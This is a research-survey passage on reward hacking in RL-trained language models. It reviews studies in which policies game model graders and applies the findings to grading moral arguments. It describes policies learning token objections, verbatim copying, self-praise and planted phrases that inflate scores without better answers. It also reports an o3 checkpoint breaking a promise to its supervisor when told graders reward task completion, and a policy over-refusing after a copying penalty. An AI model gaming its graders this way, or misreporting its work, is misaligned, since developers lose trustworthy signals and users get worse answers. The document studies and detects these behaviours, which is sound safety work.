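Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, applied this design to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question and then graded them itself, without the answer key. Zhou then trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

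During training, the grader's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a comparison run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the grader accepted and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose slightly and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely moved, so the grader's reward caused the gap to widen in the first run. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding doesn't explain the result.

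The gap has a simple upper limit:

pass rate − accuracy = share of wrong answers × false-pass rate − share of right answers × false-rejection rate

Even a grader that accepts everything can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. With 21% accuracy at the start, the limit was 79 points, and the overstatement reached 73.5. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the overstatement after training was only 8.6 points. A developer can't calculate this limit for moral arguments without knowing how many are bad. But most of the debate-portal arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected got the lowest score for rebutting objections, so the limit may be high on that dimension.

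Gaming doesn't happen in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and five random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. One run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a training setup is safe.

### What a panel of three families caught

Zhou then had other models grade the same answers. Only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was used in training. The table gives false-pass rates for one run.

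| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (training grader) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

Averaged over three runs, the strict panel passed 65% of wrong answers after training. The graders' errors did not have to overlap much for the panel to fail, although Zhou calls the failure a shared blind spot. At the individual rates in the table, three graders with independent errors would together have passed 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the failure came from training that raised every grader's false-pass rate at once. A developer who measured only how far the graders' errors overlap at one checkpoint would miss that increase.

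The same figures show how little the panel's agreement was worth. After training, it accepted 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The chance that an answer was right, given that all three graders had accepted it, was:

(0.20 × 0.64) ÷ (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.55) = 23%

Without any grading, the chance was 20%. Before training, a unanimous pass had raised it from 21% to 31%.

Using the panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three graders. Accuracy did not change, but the share of the policy's wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen grader, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

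Zhou also proves that if each grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, a panel of those graders has the same weakness. This holds for any voting rule in which an extra pass vote never hurts an answer, including majority voting and unanimity. A policy that can make its wrong answers plausible enough to convince every grader will also convince the panel. The proof assumes that all the graders respond to the same kind of plausibility. If one of them relies on something else, such as its own calculation, a panel that requires a unanimous pass can still reject the answer.

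### Shared errors in earlier ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found a similar limit in ensembles of reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model differing only in random seed, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy.

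An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining resisted gaming better than an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time when chosen by the more diverse ensemble, 87% when chosen by the less diverse one and 85% when chosen by a single reward model. But neither ensemble eliminated gaming, because all the members rewarded some of the same habits. A chat policy trained against the more diverse ensemble formatted about half of its answers as lists, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries also doubled in length.

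Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline answers but make the same errors on answers far from their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that enlarging an ensemble averages away its members' independent errors but leaves the policy fitted to any bias they share.

### Making the grader answer first

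Zhou's remedy requires the grader to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The ordinary instructions already told the grader to solve the problem independently, and a stricter version told it to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt. With the stricter version, the small Qwen grader still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it passed only 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

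Zhou's independence bound explains why this works. A grader that accepts only answers matching its own can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. The Qwen grader solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so its false-pass rate should be at most about 7%. Under the recompute prompt the rate was 72%, about ten times that limit, so the grader either didn't solve the problems itself or was influenced by the answers it was shown.

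That test used only 128 questions, but a version in which the grader never saw the policy's answer did equally well on the full test set. That version accepted 97% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer had about a 96% chance of being right. A single grader doing a different task was far more informative than graders from three families all doing the same task. When Zhou used this grader as the reward, the false-pass rate stayed at zero across about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy also stayed flat, so the grader prevented gaming but didn't make the policy better at mathematics.

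The experiment favored the grader in one respect. The policy had to answer without extended reasoning and got 20% of the problems right, while the same model got 93% right when it worked through them as a grader. A grader rarely has such an advantage over a policy working at full capability. On programming problems, having an 8-billion-parameter grader answer first reduced the amount by which its pass rate overstated the quality of the best of 16 programs from 38 points to 23. A 1.7-billion-parameter grader got worse when it answered first, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

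### Writing the objection first

In the moral case, the grader can first be shown only the recommendation, "Dana should tell the doctor", and asked for the strongest objection to it. The grader then reads the argument and checks whether it answers that objection. This is better than the more direct method, in which the grader decides whether Dana should tell the doctor and then compares verdicts, because that would reward the policy for sharing the grader's moral opinions.

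If the grader's objection is that Sam will hide his next seizure, the answered revision passes because it has Dana go to Sam first. The token revision fails because a sentence that fits every dilemma can't answer an objection specific to this one. This is an advantage over a rubric that requires only that the argument "considers an objection".

But the independence bound no longer applies. In mathematics, the last step is to check whether two numbers are equal, whereas here the grader has to judge whether a reply is adequate, so it is again assessing how convincing a text looks. It can credit the argument with a reason it never gives, or accept a reply on roughly the right topic, as Mahmoud and colleagues' graders did. A policy could learn to write paragraphs that resemble good replies to the most likely objection.

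There is also no single strongest objection. An excellent argument might address the risk that Sam could lose his job, but it would fail if the grader had written about hidden seizures. The grader could write five objections and accept an answer to any of them, but that gives the policy five chances to find a weak spot. Zhou measured how many problems the grader could solve, but no one can measure how good it is at finding objections in the same way. If it is as bad at this as the smallest model was at programming, writing the objection first could do harm. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests having the grader commit to a rubric in advance.

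A developer can test one part of the procedure, the comparison step, without a moral answer key by pairing each argument with an objection that the grader wrote for a different dilemma. An argument about Dana's promise should not pass as a reply to an objection about tax evasion, so nearly every pass is a mistake. If such passes become more common during training, the policy is learning to exploit the comparison step. The test catches only crude errors, but it measures the false-pass rate on the policy's current output, which is otherwise very hard to do in ethics.

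A related method lets an opponent write the objection after reading the argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticizes it, and the grader votes eight times after the exchange. The criticism then fits the argument, which avoids the problem of good but unexpected replies. However, the solutions in that study end in a definite answer, and the grader still has to decide who argued better.

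Commit-first grading transfers best to the factual parts of a moral argument. For example, before reading the policy's argument, a grader can look up whether a doctor in a given country can stop someone with seizures from driving.

### A penalty that increased copying

Developers who discover a trick that a model uses to raise its score often add a penalty for it. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using passages retrieved by a search system. Graders that judge these answers without a reference answer check, among other things, whether the passages support the answer's claims. Nagori trained policies on word-based measures of these criteria that take little compute, and the policies learned to copy the passages, since a passage always supports a sentence copied from it.

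On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with a hidden answer key, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Nagori counted only answers that a policy stated in its own words. Across twelve policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74), although a reference-free grader would rate the copied text as highly faithful to its sources.

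In a controlled comparison over six seeds, a penalty for bad formatting, a common anti-gaming measure, increased copying. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the outputs. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a direct penalty on copying reduced it, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of questions. Similarly, a penalty on the phrase "critics may object" could teach a policy to reword the perfunctory sentence or to stop raising objections.

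Missing scores can also hide overoptimization. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used grader, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. An average score excludes these answers, so a developer should also track how many arguments receive a score.

Some gaming did not reduce accuracy. Policies that repeated the question in their output were as accurate as before, and when a policy gave its answer first and then copied, the answer remained intact. The token sentence in Dana's case is harmless in the same way.

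### Graders that reject the same right answers

Making graders stricter reduces false passes but can make them consistently reject some correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for declining.

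In one setting, the grader was so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model had answered correctly. The grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

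Other graders of similar size and strictness would not have helped much. At least two of three graders from other laboratories also rejected 76% to 88% of the right answers that one grader rejected. The two models still lost 85% and 95% of the category when five such graders decided by majority vote. The loss did not show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. A much stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the loss, and the Llama model trained with it refused 0% of the former capitals it had known. The loss was also only 11% when Yue and Vance used no outside grader and rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training had given.

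The grading mistakes that spread to new questions were about a whole type of question or the form of an answer. When a grader wrongly accepted a single fact, the policy mostly memorized it for that one question. But when a grader favored long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A token sentence is also a matter of form, so it would probably spread the same way. Strict graders of moral arguments might also all distrust one kind of reason, such as an appeal to a promise, and the policy might then stop giving such reasons even where they are decisive. Yue and Vance did not establish whether this happens in longer, open-ended answers.

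### How much agreement is worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation between graders' errors into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

They tested this on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better.

| Panel | Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
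|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three best models came from three companies and were together equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors with one another as Gemini models did. A panel of strong and weak models was more independent, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models. Independence has no value by itself, because a grader that chose its verdicts by coin toss would be independent of all the others.

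Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were correct on 90.9% of those. Independent graders with the same individual accuracy would have been correct on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. No policy had optimized its output against the nine models. In Zhou's experiment, a policy had optimized against the graders, and a unanimous pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

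Some disagreement between graders doesn't prove independence either. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two graders from different families disagreed on about 12% of items in every run, and infers that they were scoring independently. But they could still share many errors on the 88% where they agreed. Checking each grader for contradictions can also miss shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors produce no contradictions when they are internally consistent.

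Switching to a grader from another provider helps when the grader would otherwise come from the same family as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, sometimes significantly for models from their own provider, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Otherwise, the benefit of switching is small. Even a different type of model may share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

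Different training data has a clearer effect. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two larger models, one that was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and one that was not. They found more gaming with the second. For moral arguments, this is a reason to avoid a held-out grader trained on the same rubrics or expert ratings as the training grader.

Giving graders different information may matter even more than using different models. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two open-weight graders without the answer key accepted 46% and 58% of wrong answers about solar cells, even without any optimization. Withholding the key mattered far more than the choice of grading model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gave the answering models an altered source text and the graders the original. It found no robust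 evidence that graders broadly missed the resulting errors in answers from their own model.

Ethics has no such source text, but people can supply information that a model lacks. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends evaluation materials that people build and a model can't regenerate from the question alone, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain. For moral arguments, philosophers with opposing views might write a set of objections before training begins, which only the held-out grader would see.

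On this evidence, a developer should treat agreement among frontier graders from several companies as little more than one opinion if they all read the same argument with the same instructions. A grader that performs a different task or has different information deserves more weight, although the largest measured gain came from having graders answer the question first, on problems with exact answers. For moral arguments, the developer could give a grader extra information it already has, the policy's other arguments, to read fifty at a time and check for stock sentences.

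## Signs of gaming in the arguments themselves

Reading many arguments side by side helps detect gaming only if gaming leaves signs in the text and readers can find them without an answer key. Researchers can test both conditions by deliberately building a flaw into a grader, because they then know which trick the policy could learn and can measure when it has learned it.

### Planting a known bias in the grader

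In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a testbed of this kind called CHERRL. Its reward has two parts:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model grades each answer against a rubric to produce the clean score. A second grader, running on the same model, checks only for one planted feature and sets the bonus to 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The clean score isn't a gold standard, because an ordinary grader has biases of its own. But the difference between the clean score and the score with the bonus is exactly the credit given for the planted feature, which nobody can observe in real training.

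The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two task sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy never adopted blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the special layout on HealthBench, probably because ordinary answers to those tasks rarely contain them.

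A shortcut spreads gradually, so dating its onset takes some care. Wang and colleagues looked for the first step at which two smoothed signals had both passed a threshold. One was the gap between the training score and the clean score, where a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of all answers earned the bonus. The other was the share of top-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. They tried three thresholds for the gap and four for the share, which gave twelve candidate onsets per run. They used the most common candidate as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

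| Tasks | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Interval | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
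| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Some policies improved slightly even while gaming the grader. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. The runs with planted words and blessing phrases ended at 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of that gain but still finished slightly ahead of the starting model. Only the self-praise run finished below it, at 36.1. Finding a shortcut in a policy's arguments is therefore evidence that some of the score came from the shortcut, but the arguments may also have improved in other ways.

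### Why shortcuts that accompany good work appear sooner

The odds ratios in the table measure how closely each feature went along with good work during the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Suppose a policy writes 40 good arguments and 60 bad ones, and the token sentence from Dana's case appears in 12 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. The odds of it appearing are 12 to 28 among the good arguments and 10 to 50 among the bad, so the odds ratio is about 2.1. Training with a grader that ignored the sentence would still make it more common, because rewarding good arguments also reinforces whatever else they contain. A biased grader adds a direct reward for the sentence, and that bonus applies to more arguments as the sentence spreads. When a feature's odds ratio is below 1,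 rewarding good arguments makes it less common, so it spreads only if the bonus outweighs that effect.

Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios were always exploited earlier. The order was less consistent across all six runs, where the feature with the highest ratio was exploited third. Six runs is a small sample, but the relationship also held when Wang and colleagues repeated some of them with a smaller and a larger bonus.

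The first shortcut a policy learns when writing moral arguments will probably be something careful writers also do, such as mentioning the other side. A developer who looks only for obviously bad writing would therefore likely miss it.

Shortcuts that are harder to write seem to spread more slowly after onset. In every gamed run except the one with the planted layout, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. Use of the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When explicitly asked for the layout, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A token objection takes no skill to write, so it should spread quickly. A hollow reply tailored to each dilemma is harder to write, so it would probably spread gradually over hundreds of steps, with no clear onset.

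### Dating the onset from the outputs

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that investigates a training run using software tools. It had access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores at each step, but not to the clean scores or the bonuses. The agent first compared early outputs with late ones and formed a guess about what had changed. It then wrote code to count the suspected feature at several checkpoints, found the stretch where the count rose, and read the outputs there more closely.

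The best version raised an alarm in all six runs. Four of its dates fell inside the reference intervals, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Each investigation cost about 5 cents. General-purpose coding agents given the same files also raised an alarm every time, but their dates missed the reference intervals by a total of 80 to 329 steps, compared with 11 for the specialized agent.

Two simpler monitors did much worse. They read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both missed all three HealthBench runs, and giving one of them the training scores didn't help. An answer that ends by wishing the patient well looks normal on its own, so a monitor has to compare steps to discover that such endings used to be rare. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough either. An earlier version of the agent did that in the VerInstruct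 run with planted words and put the onset at step 631, about 500 steps late.

These results are the best evidence so far that a reader can catch gaming from text alone, but the test was favorable. All six runs contained gaming, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Honest training also changes how a policy writes, and an agent looking for a change will usually find one. The agent was also better at identifying when gaming occurred than what form it took. In the run where the policy used blessing phrases, the agent blamed padding with comments about the answer, so a developer who acted on its diagnosis would have fixed the wrong problem.

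The planted features were also easy to see. Five of the researchers rated the presence of these features in 120 answers, knowing which feature to look for but not which step an answer came from. Their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues warn that subtler gaming may require human auditors or stronger outside evaluation.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

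A developer would rather know about a weakness before training than after. Stress-testing the grader shows what it accepts by mistake, but a policy can only exploit a mistake that it happens to trigger. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two considerations in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the grader wrongly accepts it

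Suppose a grader credits 60% of token objections and 25% of empty references to moral theories, and the untrained policy writes token objections in 5% of its arguments and empty references in 20%. In a training step with 256 arguments, the policy would receive about 8 undeserved rewards for objections (3% of arguments) and 13 for references (5%). The references should therefore increase first, even though the grader credits a smaller share of them.

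Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven graders that compared its answers with the correct ones. The policy produced the known tricks by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so they mixed the tricks into its earlier training in different amounts. This also let them vary how often the policy produced each trick without changing the grader.

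Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-pass rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, it was neither the pattern the grader accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. Six further runs seeded two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and a single factor predicted the other. The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs about which pattern was exploited first and roughly when.

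All the exploitation happened on hard problems, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. An accepted trick is therefore reinforced more strongly when the grader accepts few of the other answers. Lyu and colleagues calculated an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 for an accepted answer on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The equivalent in ethics would be a criterion that a policy seldom meets honestly. Answering a serious objection is a good candidate, so that criterion deserves especially close attention.

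Fixing one flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In four repeat runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern outright. Where the rule blocked the pattern that had won before, exploitation of another began only 10 to 20 steps later than exploitation of the original had. This is discouraging because developers usually fix flaws one at a time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, describes this practice for exploited features such as length. Exposure also predicts only which pattern is exploited first. In several runs, a pattern that the grader accepted more often later overtook the first one.

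The evidence comes from a single small policy and problems with whole-number answers, where a false pass is easy to recognize. A developer could still estimate exposure for a moral rubric without settling any moral question, by adding a deliberately empty sentence to arguments that fail a criterion and counting how often the grader now marks the criterion as met. The other factor in the estimate is how often the untrained policy writes similar sentences, which the developer could also count. This method covers only tricks that someone has thought of in advance.

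### Changing the form, then the content

Many tricks work through the form of a text. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of gaming examples, has a category for policies that raise a score through keywords, formatting or length without better substance. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) present in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks for this by editing a policy's output in two ways and having the grader score it again. One set of edits changes the form and keeps the content, and the other changes the content and keeps the form:

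form change = original score − average score after five form edits

content change = original score − average score after five content edits

form share = form change ÷ (form change + content change)

A form share above 0.6 counts as a sign of gaming. Akter and colleagues chose that threshold because it worked best on examples that people had labeled.

The two revisions of the argument about Dana illustrate the test. Both score 1.0 from the lenient grader, and both would drop to 0.7 without credit for considering an objection. The form edits remove stock wording such as "critics may object" and "these concerns" but keep every claim, so the token revision might end, "Promises should be kept, but Dana should tell the doctor all the same." The content edits keep the wording but swap in an objection from a dilemma about tax evasion, that taxes pay for hospitals. The token sentence still reads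 smoothly because it never depended on what the objection was. The answered revision stops making sense because "that is a reason to go to Sam first" now follows a remark about hospitals, and even a lenient grader may notice. The scores below are invented.

| | Token revision | Answered revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average after form edits | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Average after content edits | 0.94 | 0.82 |
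| Form change | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Content change | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| **Form share** | **0.80** | **0.25** |

The token revision loses credit in four of its five form edits and only one of its content edits, so the test flags it. The answered revision stays well below the threshold.

The ratio can mislead when the score changes are small or negative. If the grader were so lenient that no edit changed the answered revision's score, the form share would be zero divided by zero. If the content edits raised the token revision's score by 0.06, its form share would be 0.24 ÷ 0.18, or 1.33. The paper describes the ratio as lying between 0 and 1, but one of its examples has a form change of 0.31 and a content change of −0.12, which gives 1.63. It is safer to look at both changes separately and use the ratio only when both are clearly positive.

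The choice of edits also matters. Akter and colleagues edit content by paraphrasing an answer or extracting its key points, and they screen out edits that change the meaning. A paraphrase that passes this screen hardly changes the content, so an honest answer might also show a small content change. Swapping in a foreign objection is a much stronger edit.

Akter and colleagues compared their detector with human labels on 1,200 pairs of responses from tasks such as summarizing and following instructions. With GPT-4 as the judge, people agreed with 74.2% of the detector's alarms (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the gaming that people had labeled (its recall). These figures are for a combined detector, which also checks reasoning and tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with human ones. In a breakdown by component, the full detector's precision and recall were slightly lower,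 at 71.7% and 75.2%. Without the part that needs human scores, they fell to 69.2% and 72.1%.

Precision also depends on how common gaming is. People labeled about 17% of these responses as gaming, and the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 arguments are gamed early in a run. With the same error rates, the detector would catch about 16 of them and raise about 61 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would be wrong. A rising rate of alarms across checkpoints would be more informative than any single alarm.

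Some tricks work whatever form the text takes, so the stress test alone caught only 11% to 18% of cases in which a model confidently made things up, agreed with the user or invented citations. A moral argument with a false premise about epilepsy would pass for the same reason. Form and content are also harder to separate in a moral argument than in a summary. Replacing "Dana must tell" with "Dana might consider telling" changes the advice as well as the tone.

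### Does the policy write for its grader?

A policy can also produce good text only because it expects a grader to reward it, and reading the text would not reveal this. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published a way to measure this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the causal effect that a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers have on its behavior.

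A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions graders, but these mentions are a poor measure of reward-seeking. A companion post on OpenAI's site, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model can act on beliefs about graders without stating them, and that its stated reasoning often doesn't match its behavior. The researchers therefore changed a model's beliefs and watched how it behaved. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behavior while users or the developer want the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

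grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

A model that learned only that graders like a certain style of code might assume that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Giving users the opposite preference rules this out.

Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 on a coding task in which the model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

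To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On a harmless matter of code style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. They also trained three models, each to please one party. The method mostly identified the right party, but in three of four settings it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users ahead of the grader. The evidence of growth during training comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have absorbed the documents.

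Reward-seeking and gaming can each occur without the other. A policy that adds token objections out of habit, with no beliefs about graders, would show no gap. A reward-seeking policy with an excellent grader would write excellent arguments. The measure is still useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide which arguments are good.

Nobody has reported trying it on moral arguments, but the same design would work there. One copy of the policy would be told that graders reward firm verdicts while the people asking want help thinking, and the other copy would be told the reverse. If an early checkpoint gave Dana the same advice in both cases and a late one gave whichever kind of answer graders were said to reward, training would have made the policy's moral advice depend on what it is told about graders. Developers should worry about that even if every argument reads well.

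### Candidate signs in moral arguments

None of these experiments tested for gaming in moral arguments, so the signs below are hypotheses. They come from asking two questions about each criterion in a typical rubric. The first is what is the least a policy could write to satisfy a lenient grader, which may give partial credit, supply missing reasons or accept a loose match. The second is what would have to change elsewhere in the argument if the policy had actually met the criterion.

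**Token objections** are mentioned but not really considered. The criterion is usually some version of "considers an objection", and an argument can meet it with a sentence that mentions one and moves on. An argument that really considers an objection either changes its recommendation, as when Dana goes to Sam first, or gives a reason to keep it. A developer can check for this by replacing the objection with one from another dilemma and seeing whether the passage still reads naturally. A brief treatment is fine when the argument has already answered the objection, or when the objection needs only a short reply, as "Sam will be furious" does.

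If a rubric rewards drawing on ethical theories or recognizing several moral perspectives, a policy may name theories without using them. For example, it could add, "From a deontological perspective the promise matters, while a utilitarian would look to the consequences." The original argument about Dana already made both points without the labels. If a reader can delete the names without any step losing support, the names added nothing to the argument.

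There is some evidence that graders are vulnerable to jargon and vague claims. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to use more technical language or make vaguer claims, while keeping the rest as similar as they could. For each feature, reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, and they favored the jargon and the vagueness much more than people did. The questions were not about ethics, though. Naming a theory is not a sign of gaming when the user asked for one, or when the name points a trained reader to a longer argument the writer relies on.

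Vague hedges can be a sign of gaming because rubrics often reward humility, as the one for MoReBench's climbing dilemma does. A sentence such as "The right choice may depend on many factors" is an easy way to meet that criterion. A useful hedge names a factor and its effect, for instance that Dana can keep her promise if Sam has already stopped driving. A vague hedge is still legitimate when it expresses real uncertainty that Dana has no way to resolve, such as whether Sam will ever forgive her.

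A developer should watch for both increases and decreases in hedging during training, because graders differ. The preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured suggests that hedging will increase. But *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a moral training run in which hedged advice became rarer.

Four other common criteria have cheap substitutes of the same kind.

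| Criterion | Cheap substitute | What real work would add | When the substitute is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies who is affected | "This affects Sam, his family, his employer and society" | An interest for each party that counts for or against an option | The user asked who might be affected |
| Weighs competing values | "After carefully weighing both sides" | A reason why one value matters more in this case | The comparison is obvious, as with a life against a small embarrassment |
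| Gives helpful guidance | "Communicate openly and seek support" | Something Dana could do today, and what to do if it fails | The user wants reassurance about a decision already made |
| Reasons clearly | "This balanced analysis considers every perspective" | Nothing, because the reasoning should show it | A long answer needs a line to tell the reader where it has got to |

### From a sign to an estimate

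A single argument with one of these features proves very little, since good writers produce all of them. What matters is whether a feature becomes more common during training and whether the grader rewards it. A developer can measure the first by having a reader who doesn't know the checkpoint count the feature in arguments about the same dilemmas. For the second, the developer deletes the feature from a sample of arguments and has the training grader score them again. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much of a score increase the feature explains:

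score explained = rise in the feature's frequency × average score lost when it is deleted

Suppose that the share of arguments with a token objection rises from 10% to 60%, and that deleting one lowers an argument's training score by an average of 0.2. If the average training score rose by 0.25 in total, token objections account for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of that increase, or two-fifths. The estimate depends on correctly judging that the deleted sentences were empty. A reader who counted every short objection as a token one would overstate the gaming.

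The developer should write the list of signs before training begins. If the list has seven signs that vary independently and none has really changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If someone notices a sign only after reading arguments from late in training, the developer should count it again on new dilemmas. The developer should also keep the list out of the reward, because the policy may otherwise learn to avoid the listed signs by rewording its arguments.

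The remaining 0.15 of the increase in the example could come from better arguments or from shortcuts that aren't on the list. Counting the listed signs more carefully won't show how much comes from each.

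## Blind re-rating by people

To check whether the unexplained part of a score increase reflects better arguments, a developer can ask people to compare arguments from early and late in training. People can notice faults that nobody thought to list, and their mistakes may differ from a model grader's.

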